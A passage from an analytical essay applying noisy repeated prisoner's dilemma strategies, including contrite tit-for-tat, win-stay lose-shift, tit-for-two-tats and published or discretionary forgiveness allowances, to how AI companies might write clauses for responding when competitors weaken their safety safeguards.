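Deterrence sets a separate requirement. A rival that cuts deliberately saves c. A correct verdict then costs it b, while a wrong one lets it cut again at the other side's expense and save another c. The cut does not pay if

ab ≥ c + (1 − a)c, or equivalently a ≥ 2c/(b + c).

| b/c | Accuracy needed for complaints to be worthwhile | Accuracy needed to deter cuts |
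|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |

When b is large, even an unreliable arbitrator would deter cuts, but developers would rather overlook a cut than complain and risk losing the case. Fees make them even more reluctant to complain. If b/c is 3 and a complaint costs half as much as keeping the safeguard, the arbitrator must be right 88 percent of the time for complaints to be worthwhile, up from 75 percent without the fee.

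One important advantage of arbitration for AI developers is that it can settle disputes about definitions as well as facts. However, the arbitrator would need to see each company's internal safeguards, and both companies would have to act on verdicts even when they thought them wrong.

### Apologies and what they have to cost

Another approach is to let the developer at fault pay the other, rather than have the other cut its safeguards in return. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated 100 players who could agree in advance to cooperate in every round. A player who broke the agreement owed compensation, and the agreement ended. In one version, that player could preserve the agreement by paying the other player a smaller sum as an apology.

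Cooperative players who apologized for their mistakes did best when the apology cost more than c, the amount a player saves by defecting, but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement. When it cost less than c, players who defected on purpose and apologized every time took over, because they still gained from each defection.

The prior agreement mattered as much as the price of an apology. Han, Pereira and colleagues compared apologizers who first secured an agreement with those who did not in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* With b = 2, c = 1 and a 5 percent error rate, the population spent 75 percent of its time using the apology rule when there were agreements, and 23 percent when there were none. Without agreements, the most common players, at 48 percent, were defectors who accepted apologies but never made any. Apologies could hold off these players without an agreement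 only if b was more than six times c, and the researchers note that ordinary tit-for-tat already produces plenty of cooperation under such easy conditions.

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains, in a review of these models, that an apology can also work when the player apologizing gives up little, as long as players cannot fake it. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be to give an outside evaluator records made before anyone knew about the lapse, such as the original test plan and monitoring logs. These would be harder to invent afterwards than a statement of regret.

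### Combining tit-for-tat with its opposite

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for a rule that corrects slips without relying on standing, payments or chance. They examined all 65,536 rules that use only the moves of the last two rounds. A rule had to restore cooperation with a copy of itself, take advantage of unconditional cooperators, and prevent any opponent from repeatedly earning more than the rule does. Only four rules met all three requirements, and they differed only in their response when both players slipped at once.

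The version they chose plays tit-for-tat until the player notices that it has slipped. The player then does the *opposite* of the other side's last move until both cooperate again, or until the other side defects twice in a row while the player cooperates. If the rival slips and both developers follow the rule, they recover like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | cut (slip) | cut | keep | keep |
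| Clause-holder | keep | cut | cut | keep |

The rival can safely publish this plan because it starts the correction only after its own slip, so the other side cannot trigger the lenient moves at will. In simulations against the 16 deterministic rules that use only the last round, with 1 percent errors and b/c = 2, the combined rule took over almost the whole population from 99.3 percent of the starting mixtures. But those 16 rules had shorter memories than the combined rule and did not include contrite tit-for-tat.

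The rule has a serious drawback for safeguards, because a company that discovered its own lapse would have to leave its safeguards weakened for another release to make its second cut coincide with the other side's response. If the other side never responded, the company would keep cutting. Each slip harms both developers twice as much as it would under contrite tit-for-tat. Yi and colleagues expect cooperation to recover from misreadings too, but only over a period comparable to the time between slips, which would be on the order of a hundred releases at a slip rate of 1 percent.

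### What contrition would ask of an AI developer

In practice, contrition would mean disclosing a lapse, repairing it, and not treating a competitor's response as a new provocation. A company could commit to the last part in a published clause, stating that it will not weaken its safeguards when a competitor cuts safeguards in response to the company's own lapse. The company would then lose the benefit of the competitor's safeguards for about one release, and everyone else would bear the added risk during that time.

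The promise works best if other companies know about the original lapse, because standing is useful among several developers only if it is public. Suppose company A lapses and company B cuts its safeguards in response. Company C, which has not heard about A's lapse, sees only an unprovoked cut by B and may respond with a cut of its own. A's silence would then start a series of retaliatory cuts between B and C, though neither had done anything wrong.

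A company might label a deliberate cut a slip. Under strict contrite tit-for-tat it gains nothing by doing so, because the rule prescribes the same response to every cut, whatever the intent. The label helps once competitors excuse accidents. A deliberate cut that passes for an accident then goes unanswered, as if the clause-holder had forgiven it, so the deterrence limit applies. With b/c = 2 and the earlier figures of 80 percent detection, 5 percent false alarms and δ = 0.9, a company gains from deliberate cuts once more than 26 percent of those that competitors notice pass for accidents.

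A company's record can help expose false claims. Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* gives a technique for judging whether a move that departs from a player's usual behavior is the result of noise. AI companies provide much less data than players in a long game, but repeated excuses soon become implausible. If a company's true slip rate were 5 percent per release, it would have two or more slips in ten releases about 9 percent of the time, which is unremarkable, but three or more only about 1 percent of the time.

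It is harder to get companies to disclose their lapses than to accept the response. If competitors respond to every cut they learn about, a company that admits a lapse raises the chance of a response from 80 to 100 percent. It would do better to stay quiet and be contrite only if caught. To encourage disclosure, competitors have to treat an admitted lapse more gently than one they discover, but not so gently that cutting and confessing becomes profitable.

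With the same figures, hiding a cut costs a company 0.8 × 0.9b, or 1.44c, in expected responses. The total cost of admitting it, including any legal and commercial damage, therefore has to be below 1.44c. It also has to be above 1.09c, which is the c that the cut saved plus 0.09c for the false alarms that the company would have risked anyway. The apology models gave a similar range, in which an apology costs more than the gain from defecting and less than the penalty for breaking the agreement.

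| Legal and commercial cost of admitting a lapse | Share of admitted lapses competitors should leave unanswered |
|---|---|
| none | 20% to 39% |
| 0.5c | 48% to 67% |
| more than 1.44c | even 100% is not enough to make disclosure worthwhile |

Nobody knows where AI companies would fall in this table. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite research showing that apologies for medical errors led to fewer lawsuits and lower settlements, and that customers were more likely to stay with a company that apologized. But a hospital usually faces one patient at a time, while an AI company may face regulators, investors and many claimants at once. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own statements to the state, so other companies could reasonably conclude that candor raises their legal risk.

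The comparison also leaves out what happens when someone discovers a hidden lapse. If courts and customers punish concealment more severely than the lapse, hiding costs more than 1.44c, and companies have reason to disclose even when admission is costly. Regulators could strengthen that incentive by setting lower penalties for lapses that companies promptly report themselves.

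## Repeating what worked: win-stay lose-shift

Contrite tit-for-tat fails when two developers disagree about who cut safeguards first. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, doesn't require them to agree. A player repeats its last move if that move gave a high payoff (T or R) and switches if it gave a low one (P or S).

| Last round | Payoff | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| both kept | R | keep |
| cut while the other kept | T | cut |
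| both cut | P | keep |
| kept while the other cut | S | cut |

In other words, a developer keeps its safeguards if both made the same move last time, and cuts them if the moves differed.

### Recovery without blame

Suppose both developers follow the rule and the rival slips in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | keep | cut (slip) | cut | keep |
| Clause-holder | keep | keep | cut | keep |

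The rival did well from its slip, so it cuts safeguards again in round 3. The clause-holder did badly by keeping its safeguards, so it switches to cutting. Both do badly when both cut, so both switch back to keeping in round 4.

The rule also recovers from misreadings, as Boerlijst and colleagues show with an example. If the clause-holder mistakes a kept safeguard for a cut in round 2, it cuts alone in round 3, both cut in round 4, and both keep their safeguards in round 5. Two contrite players would have gone on taking turns cutting.

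How well the rule copes with slips over a long game is easy to calculate. With a slip rate of ε, the two developers make the same move in any round with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), whatever happened before. From round 2 onwards, each therefore keeps its safeguards with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)³.

That chance is 97 percent at a slip rate of 1 percent and 86 percent at 5 percent. A tit-for-tat pair has the same chance in its third round, but it then keeps falling. Contrite players do slightly better, at 98 and 91 percent, because a slip leads to only one further cut between them instead of two.

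A lasting dispute over definitions is harder to repair than a single misreading. Suppose the clause-holder counts one of the rival's regular practices as a cut and the rival does not. The clause-holder then sees a cut in every round, so it alternates between keeping and cutting its safeguards. The rival reacts to those moves, and the pair cycles through all four outcomes, with each developer keeping its safeguards half the time. Tit-for-tat would still do worse, because the same dispute would lead both developers to cut permanently.

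Recovery also depends on the two developers moving at the same time. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, note that the rule does not correct errors when players take turns. If the rival cuts its safeguards by mistake, the clause-holder cuts its own. The rival sees that both have cut and restores its safeguards, but this gives the clause-holder a good result from cutting, so it cuts again. Each developer then keeps its safeguards at only one release in three until one of them makes another error. This is a serious weakness for AI companies, which release their models at different times.

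### When it deters

Against a rival that always cuts, a developer following this rule keeps and cuts in alternate rounds, because neither move pays well. The rival gets T in one round and P in the next. To deter it, mutual keeping has to pay more than the average of the two:

R > (T + P)/2, or equivalently 2R > T + P.

If later rounds count for less, the rival compares T + δP from two rounds of cutting with R + δR from two rounds of keeping. The comparison is the same for a rival that cuts just once and then follows the rule, because it also gets T and then P before mutual keeping resumes. In the simpler game, keeping pays better if (1 + δ)(b − c) is greater than b, which means

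b/c > 1 + 1/δ.

Tit-for-tat needs a b/c of only 1/δ, so this threshold is always higher by one. It is 2 without discounting, 2.11 at δ = 0.9 and 3 at δ = 0.5. These figures assume that nobody makes errors.

A generous tit-for-tat clause would have the same threshold if it forgave a share δ/(1 + δ) of cuts, or 47 percent at δ = 0.9. Two developers with that clause would recover from slips a little better, keeping their safeguards about 90 percent of the time at a 5 percent slip rate, compared with 86 percent under win-stay lose-shift. The main advantage of win-stay lose-shift over generosity is that it involves no chance, so a company could publish the rule and a competitor could check whether the company was following it.

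Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie on the boundary, because T + P and 2R both equal 6. Without discounting, the rival averages 3 points a round whether it always cuts or always keeps. With any discounting, cutting is better because the 5 points come before the 1. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of cutting are worth 5.9 points and two rounds of keeping are worth 5.7. By Axelrod's condition, tit-for-tat deters cutting with these payoffs whenever δ is at least two thirds.

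Boerlijst and colleagues ran some of their simulations at this boundary. Pure win-stay lose-shift was no longer stable there, but some populations still settled on mixtures of similar rules.

### Success in simulated populations

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation, which favored generous tit-for-tat, included only rules that depend on the other side's last move. Win-stay lose-shift also depends on the player's own last move, so the simulation excluded it. Nowak and Sigmund removed that restriction in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

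*The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) describes how simulations of this kind work. Each rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. From time to time the computer adds a small group of players with a new, randomly chosen rule, and the group grows or shrinks according to its score. The runs took very different paths, but win-stay lose-shift often dominated the population by the end.

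Win-stay lose-shift could not spread among constant defectors, who exploit it every second round. A stricter rule such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger had to displace the defectors first. Win-stay lose-shift could then take over because it recovers from errors.

Win-stay lose-shift also stops the drift towards unconditional cooperation. When a player using it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, the defection scores well and goes unpunished, so the player keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly in a population of win-stay lose-shift players.

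Imhof and colleagues made the comparison more exact by calculating what happens in a finite population whose players sometimes slip. At each step one player reproduces, and its offspring replaces a player chosen at random. Players with higher scores are more likely to reproduce. Very rarely, the offspring uses a different rule from its parent. When the population is large and such changes are rare enough, nearly all players use the same rule almost all the time, so the researchers could work out which one.

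Constant defection won when the available rules were constant defection, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat. With win-stay lose-shift in place of tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift won if b/c was above 3, or above a somewhat higher threshold when scores strongly affected reproduction. With all four rules available, win-stay lose-shift won whenever b/c was above 2, and constant defection won below that. Tit-for-tat never won, but it helped win-stay lose-shift by displacing the defectors.

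Against constant defectors, a player using win-stay lose-shift averages −c/2 and the defector averages b/2, so in a population split equally between the two, win-stay lose-shift scores better only if b/c is above 3. If tit-for-tat has already removed the defectors, win-stay lose-shift only has to keep them from coming back, which requires b/c above 2.

The researchers then added generous tit-for-tat and computed the results for 10,000 players. The table shows how much of the time each listed rule prevailed. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation prevailed the rest of the time.

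| b/c | Share of cuts the generous rule forgives | Constant defection | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 36% | 63% | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 33⅓% | 95% | 4% | under 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 67% | 2% |
| 2 | 33⅓% | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 3% | 2% | 94% |
| 2.5 | 33⅓% | 2% | 5% | 93% |

When b/c was 3, win-stay lose-shift almost always prevailed. When it was 1.5, forgiving a third of cuts was exactly at the deterrence limit of 1 − c/b, and constant defection nearly always prevailed. A generous rule well below the limit did much better. A developer that knew b/c was above 2 would have some reason to prefer win-stay lose-shift, but one that did not know would be safer with slightly generous tit-for-tat.

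Two general results also favor the rule. Dal Bó and Pujals proved that it can withstand small invasions by any mixture of other rules if players are patient and errors are rare, although they note that experiments have given it little support. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies two players that learn from experience and occasionally try a different move. When they rarely experiment, the only pairings that can last are both players always defecting, both using grim trigger, or both using win-stay lose-shift, and tit-for-tat is always unstable.

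### Axelrod's objections

Axelrod objected that the 1993 simulation had no discounting, that win-stay lose-shift did poorly in the noisy tournament he ran with Jianzhong Wu, and that the rule is easy to exploit. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) treats it as one of three approaches to noise, alongside generosity and contrition.

The objection about discounting matters most near the boundary, where any impatience makes cutting profitable. It also applies to Imhof and colleagues, who assume an infinitely repeated game in which all rounds count equally. With discounting, their lower threshold for b/c would rise from 2 to 1 + 1/δ. The change is small for a patient AI developer but large for one that expects the race to end within a few releases. If each release has a one in three chance of being the last that matters, b/c must exceed 2.5.

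Whether easy exploitation is a problem depends on why the rival cuts its safeguards. When b/c is above the threshold, a rival earns less by always cutting them than by keeping them, so a rival that compares the two has no reason to always cut. But some rivals may cut anyway because they misjudge their own interests or have no money for safeguards. A company that followed the rule against such a rival would pay for safeguards at every other release and get nothing in return.

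In the evolutionary models, this loss is temporary because defectors who do badly eventually disappear. In a tournament, a player faces every entrant, including those that defect to their own disadvantage. The leading AI companies are more like tournament entrants, since a company can't wait for its competitors to disappear. The poor tournament result is therefore more relevant to a safeguard clause than the success in simulated populations, although that result also depends on which rules the other entrants used.

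### Win-stay lose-shift as a clause

A clause based on this rule would have to compare safeguards rather than payoffs. Much of the benefit b is a lower risk of disaster, and a company cannot tell from one release to the next whether that risk has gone down. The clause would read roughly: "We will keep our safeguards at the next release if we and our competitor both kept them last time, or if we both cut them. Otherwise we will cut them."

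Win-stay lose-shift has an unacceptable consequence for a company that cuts its safeguards by accident. If the competitor keeps its own safeguards in response, the rule requires the company to go on cutting. Against a competitor that always intends to keep its safeguards, this would continue until one of them slipped again, which takes about 50 releases on average at a slip rate of 1 percent and about 10 at 5 percent.

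This rule would have had a perverse result in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had followed it and competitors had kept their safeguards, OpenAI would have continued testing without its usual safeguards, instead of pausing some training and extending its monitoring.

A competitor that promptly repairs its own lapse would also fare badly under win-stay lose-shift. Suppose it lets its safeguards slip at one release and restores them at the next, just as the clause-holder cuts its own in response. The clause-holder benefits from that cut, so it repeats it at the following release. The competitor would have to weaken its safeguards a second time to get the clause-holder to restore its own. Under contrite tit-for-tat, the clause-holder would restore its safeguards after the competitor's repair.

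The other, more useful consequence is that after both developers have cut safeguards, each restores them at the next release without proof that the other is doing the same. Under tit-for-tat, both would keep cutting, each waiting for the other to change. Waiting for proof could take a long time, while a company that restores safeguards without it risks being the only one to have them for one release.

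A company could adopt this part alone. It would follow tit-for-tat, except that after both developers had cut safeguards, it would restore its own at its next release. If two developers with this clause release in turn and one cuts by mistake, the other cuts in response, the first restores its safeguards because both have cut, and the other then does the same. This is close to the rule that did best in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. If they release at the same time, however, a mistaken cut leads them to take turns cutting rather than cut together, and they still need generosity or contrition to stop.

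Restoring safeguards too readily would again invite a rival to cut permanently. Let r be the probability that the clause-holder restores its safeguards after both have cut. Against a rival that always cuts, it keeps them in a share r/(1 + r) of rounds, so the rival averages br/(1 + r). With perfect information and no discounting, cutting does not pay as long as

r ≤ b/c − 1.

The clause-holder can therefore restore its safeguards every time if b/c is at least 2, but only half the time if b/c is 1.5. Since nobody knows the ratio, a cautious company could restore them once and then wait for evidence that its rival had done the same. A rival that kept cutting would gain b for only one release.

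## Overlooking the first cut: tit-for-two-tats and announced allowances

A developer could also ignore a rival's isolated cuts and respond only to repeated ones. The best-known such rule is tit-for-two-tats, which responds only after two cuts in a row. A harsher variant, two-tits-for-two-tats, waits just as long but then makes two cuts.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish *leniency*, which is leaving the first cut unanswered, from *forgiveness*, which is going back to keeping safeguards after answering a cut. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. A developer that overlooked one cut and then abandoned its safeguards for good after a second would be lenient but not forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats is both. Despite its name, the forgiveness rate g measures leniency in this sense.

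Leniency prevents echoes very well. If two developers both follow tit-for-two-tats and slip at 5 percent of releases, each keeps its safeguards just under 95 percent of the time, almost as often as if neither ever responded to the other. With 80 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms, they keep them about 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under tit-for-tat. Unlike win-stay lose-shift, the rule also works when developers take turns releasing models. It fails in a lasting dispute over definitions, because a clause-holder that sees a cut at every release soon sees two in a row.

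### The alternating rival

Without noise, a rival that cuts at every other release never makes two cuts in a row, so the clause-holder never cuts in response under either version of the rule. The rival averages b − c/2 per round, instead of the b − c it would get by always keeping its safeguards, and the clause-holder averages b/2 − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the rival gets 2.5 and the clause-holder gets 0.5, instead of 2 each. When b is less than 2c, the clause-holder does worse than if both developers always cut.

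Noise makes this riskier for the rival. If it accidentally cuts its safeguards at a release where it meant to keep them, it makes three cuts in a row.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating rival | cut | cut (slip) | cut | keep | cut | keep |
| Tit-for-two-tats | keep | keep | cut | cut | keep | keep |
| Two-tits-for-two-tats | keep | keep | cut | cut | cut | keep |

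Let ε be the slip rate. In any two successive rounds, the alternating rival means to cut once and keep once, so both moves come out as cuts with probability ε(1 − ε). For a rival that always means to keep, the probability is ε². Alternating therefore raises the chance of an answer in each round by ε(1 − 2ε), and it saves c in half of the rounds. Without discounting, it stops paying only if

b/c ≥ 1/(2ε(1 − 2ε)).

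| Slip rate | b/c needed under tit-for-two-tats | b/c needed under two-tits-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 34 |
| 5% | 11 | 7.5 |
| 12.5% | 5.3 | 3.7 |

So noise rarely protects the clause-holder unless mistakes are very common or b is far larger than c. A rival that knows how others recorded its last release can do even better by skipping a planned cut whenever it has just made a mistake. This doubles the figures for tit-for-two-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion from simulated payoffs. When one move in eight went wrong, a player facing tit-for-two-tats earned more by alternating than by also playing tit-for-two-tats, at every b/c they tested up to 4.

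They also found a lenient rule that noise can make safer. A player using it stops cooperating permanently after two successive rounds in which either side defected. Without errors, a first defection goes unpunished. With errors, an accident by either side in the next round would end cooperation permanently, so even a first defection is risky. With b/c = 4 and δ = 7/8, two players using this rule have no reason to depart from it if the error rate is between about 3 and 28 percent. But two developers with a 5 percent slip rate would accidentally trigger permanent defection after about 115 releases on average, and they would never restore their safeguards.

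### Leniency in the laboratory

The experiment used to check the deterrence limit is also the main evidence on how people use leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people to play for money at a Harvard laboratory, in games that averaged about eight rounds. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group.

In the main groups, a computer reversed one move in eight. It reversed one in sixteen in one control group and none in another. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. They changed partners after every game.

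| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency: cooperated just after partner's first defection | Forgiveness: resumed cooperating after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The text of the paper gives 17 percent for leniency at b/c = 1.5, but its summary statistics and a later paper by the same researchers both give 29.)

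Noise made players much more patient with a partner's first defection. In games with errors and a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 2, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time just after that defection. They did so 13 to 42 percent of the time in the control group without errors and in two earlier experiments without noise.

Many players said they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. They do not seem to have done so out of kindness, since players who gave away more money in a separate task afterwards were no more lenient than the rest.

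The researchers then estimated which of 20 rules best described each group's last four games. At b/c = 4 with the higher error rate, tit-for-two-tats was the most common cooperative rule, at 20 percent, and its harsher variant accounted for 12 percent. At b/c = 2, nobody seemed to use tit-for-two-tats. Players there preferred rules that waited for two or three bad rounds in a row and then defected forever, and these rules together accounted for 46 percent. Tit-for-tat accounted for only 6 to 9 percent wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium, and win-stay lose-shift did not appear.

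In each of those three groups, the highest-earning rule that people used was lenient: permanent retaliation after two bad rounds at b/c = 2, two-tits-for-two-tats at 2.5, and tit-for-two-tats at 4. These rules earned only slightly more than tit-for-tat. At b/c = 4, tit-for-two-tats earned an estimated 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection. At b/c = 1.5, constant defection was the most common rule, at 29 percent, and earned the most. Tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much, so leniency does not help when the temptation to defect is too strong.

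Tit-for-two-tats did well partly because almost nobody exploited it. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that defecting in the first round and then following a lenient rule would have earned more than any rule players used, by 0.2 percent at b/c = 4 and about 5 percent at b/c = 2, but no one seems to have played this way in those groups. People in a 90-minute session had to guess their partner's rule, whereas an AI company could read a competitor's published clause and have staff look for ways to exploit it.

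Another team replicated Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment in 2016, but the level of cooperation seems to depend on who plays. Under almost the same conditions at b/c = 2, students in Nottingham cooperated in 33 percent of rounds, compared with 49 percent at Harvard.

### Knowing whether a cut was deliberate

In a follow-up, *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), players also saw what their partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose from 32 to 60 percent at b/c = 1.5 and from 59 to 75 percent at b/c = 4, about as high as in games without errors. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players followed the intention 82 percent of the time.

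Players also used simpler rules. At b/c = 4, the share of cooperative rules that looked back no further than one round rose from 43 to 81 percent, and leniency fell from 66 to 55 percent. Much of the earlier leniency therefore seems to have been a way to find out what the partner intended. A developer that can learn whether a rival's cut was deliberate, for example from an outside evaluator with access to internal records, needs a smaller allowance for first cuts.

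A rival's own account of what it did is much less useful. In the Nottingham sessions of *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), some players had to send a message with each move stating what they had chosen, and they could lie. Messages raised cooperation from 33 to 44 percent at b/c = 2. At b/c = 1.5, cooperation went from 25 to 21 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

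At b/c = 2, players whose partner appeared to defect but claimed to have cooperated forgave the partner 52 percent of the time if the partner had cooperated in the previous round. They forgave only 16 percent of the time if it was the partner's second such claim in a row. Only 24 percent of these claims were true, and at b/c = 1.5 only 8 percent were. An AI company that excused every first cut its rival described as an accident would probably excuse many deliberate ones.

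Better evidence can also make people too strict. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave some players signals that sometimes proved that one side had defected. In theory, cooperation could be an equilibrium only with these signals. More than half of the players who received them used the extra information, mostly by defecting forever once they had proof. Yet players with the signals cooperated no more than players without them, because they punished so often and the players without them were more lenient. A company that obtains better evidence about its rivals would also have to resist punishing too often.

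### A published allowance

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so rivals can't count on a safeguard cut going unmatched. But a company can hardly announce that it will decide at random whether to weaken its own safeguards. Regulators and customers would reasonably ask why it was leaving public safety to chance.

A fixed allowance is easier to defend. A clause could commit the company to overlooking an apparent cut by a competitor unless it has seen another in any of that competitor's previous n − 1 releases. Tit-for-two-tats is the case where n is 2.

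A rival can use this allowance deliberately, but doing so has a cost. For the next n − 1 releases, the clause-holder will answer any further cut it sees, including a false alarm that it would otherwise have overlooked. With d, f and δ as before, and a reply at the next release, the first false alarm comes k releases later with probability f(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹, and the answer comes one release after that. A deliberate first cut does not pay if

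b × (d − f) × [the sum of f(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹δᵏ⁺¹ for k from 1 to n − 1] ≥ c.

The table uses 80 percent detection, 5 percent false alarms and δ = 0.9.

| Window (n releases) | How often a rival can make a free cut | Smallest b/c at which it would rather not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | every 2nd release | 33 |
| 4 | every 4th release | 13 |
| 10 | every 10th release | 6.3 |
| 20 | every 20th release | 5.0 |

A clause that forgave a third of cuts at random would deter every cut at a b/c of 2.22. At ratios between 2.22 and 5, it would still deter every cut, but a rival would use up any of these fixed allowances.

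A fixed allowance limits the damage if the company has misjudged b/c. When random forgiveness exceeds the deterrence limit, the rival can gain by cutting at every release. A fixed allowance gives the rival only one free cut per window. The company answers every further cut it sees, which is enough to deter those cuts at a b/c of about 1.5, as under tit-for-tat. A company unsure of b/c might reasonably accept a small, predictable loss for this protection.

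The window should move with each release instead of resetting on a fixed date. If a company promised to overlook one cut per calendar year, an unused allowance would expire in December, so a rival would lose nothing by cutting at its last release of the year.

The loss also grows with the number of competitors. If eight rivals each used a one-in-ten allowance at different times, one of them would have weaker safeguards in eight rounds out of ten. Where the danger depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards, such an allowance would leave very little protection. A company with many competitors could instead set one allowance for all of them, but one rival could use it up, and the others could then face a reply to their own slips.

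A company could also randomize its inspections instead of its replies. It could announce that it will closely examine a randomly chosen two thirds of its competitors' releases and respond to every cut it finds. Forgiving a third of cuts at random would have the same effect on a competitor's incentives, since both multiply d − f by two thirds. Random inspection is also familiar from tax audits and drug testing, so it would be easier to justify than random forgiveness. It works only for cuts that outsiders cannot see without an inspection, and only if competitors do not know beforehand which releases the company will examine.

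### Hidden and discretionary allowances

A company could instead keep secret how much it will overlook. Its rivals then cannot plan around the allowance, but they also cannot tell a company that forgives some cuts from one that never responds. Suppose a rival thinks the clause-holder is equally likely to forgive a third of cuts or all of them. The rival expects two thirds of its cuts to go unanswered, and after one unanswered cut it should raise that estimate to 83 percent. By the baseline limit, b/c must be at least 3 to deter the first cut but at least 6 to deter the next one.

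A hidden rule is also hard to trust, because nobody can check whether the company follows it. Whether the company ignores a rival's cut or matches it, it can claim that its rule said to. It could solve this problem by publishing the forgiveness rate, choosing at random in advance which cuts to forgive, and leaving the sealed list with an auditor. Rivals would know the rate but not which cuts would go unanswered, and the auditor could later confirm that the company had followed the list. The public objection to deciding by lot would remain.

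With a discretionary allowance, the company announces that it *may* respond and decides case by case. OpenAI's existing clause has this form. This discretion lets the company consider how severe a cut was, whether it was deliberate and how quickly the rival repaired it.

Some experimental evidence supports handling problems as they arise. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) let pairs of players chat freely in noisy repeated games. When both players saw the same noisy signals, cooperation fell by 31 percentage points over eleven rounds if the pair could talk only before the game, but by 8 points if they could talk before every round. In the last three games, players who had cooperated and then received a bad signal cooperated again 43 percent of the time without chat, 68 percent with chat beforehand and 79 percent with chat throughout.

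Few pairs agreed in advance on what to do about a bad signal. When one came, pairs mostly exchanged information and expressed disappointment, which was usually enough to stop them from switching to defection. AI companies may find this harder. As Dvorak and Fehrler point out, price-fixing cartels also rely on regular talk among competitors, so companies might have to restrict such contact to safety matters or arrange it through an outside body.

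Discretion's main weakness is credibility. A company that wants to avoid a conflict can excuse any cut, and one that is falling behind can use a rival's minor slip to justify a cut it already wanted to make. Competitors know this, so they may expect too little response to their deliberate cuts and too much to their accidents. Competitors are deterred only by the difference between what they risk by cutting safeguards and what they risk by keeping them, and these expectations reduce that difference.

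A company could limit its discretion without giving it up. Its clause could excuse at most one cut per competitor in any ten consecutive releases, and only if an outside evaluator finds that the cut was accidental and the competitor has already repaired it. A deliberate cut would then go unanswered only if the company missed it or the evaluator mistook it for an accident. At b/c = 2, the earlier 26 percent limit on deliberate cuts that pass for accidents would apply to the evaluator's mistakes. The company would still have to explain each cut it excused.

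## How the rules fared in noisy tournaments and with human players

Researchers have run noisy tournaments and had people play against programs to study how a rule fares among several rivals that follow different rules, some of which cope badly with noise. A developer cannot learn this from the deterrence limit.

### The first noisy tournaments

In 1991, Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout ran one of the earliest noisy tournaments. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) lists it as having 13 entries. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while the successful rules were mostly generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. With so few entries, the ranking could easily have depended on who happened to enter.

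Wu and Axelrod used a larger and better-known set of opponents, the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) reports that Wu and Axelrod reversed 1 percent of moves and tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The generous and contrite rules did well, but win-stay lose-shift did poorly.

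Those 63 rules were written for a game without noise. Generosity was highly effective against such opponents, which had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, Wu and Axelrod found contrition even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

In a 1996 simulation by Signorino, cited in Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar's *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (2002), negative noise was more likely to start an echo than positive noise, which makes a move more cooperative than the player intended.

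### Why the ranking depends on the opponents

A small calculation shows where Wu and Axelrod's pattern comes from. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, each player slips in 1 percent of rounds, and the generous player forgives a third of cuts. If neither player ever cut, each would earn 2 points a round. The table gives the long-run average for the player in the left-hand column.

| Own rule | Against tit-for-tat | Against contrite tit-for-tat | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against constant cutting |
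|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.92 | 0.01 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1.32 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 0.01 |
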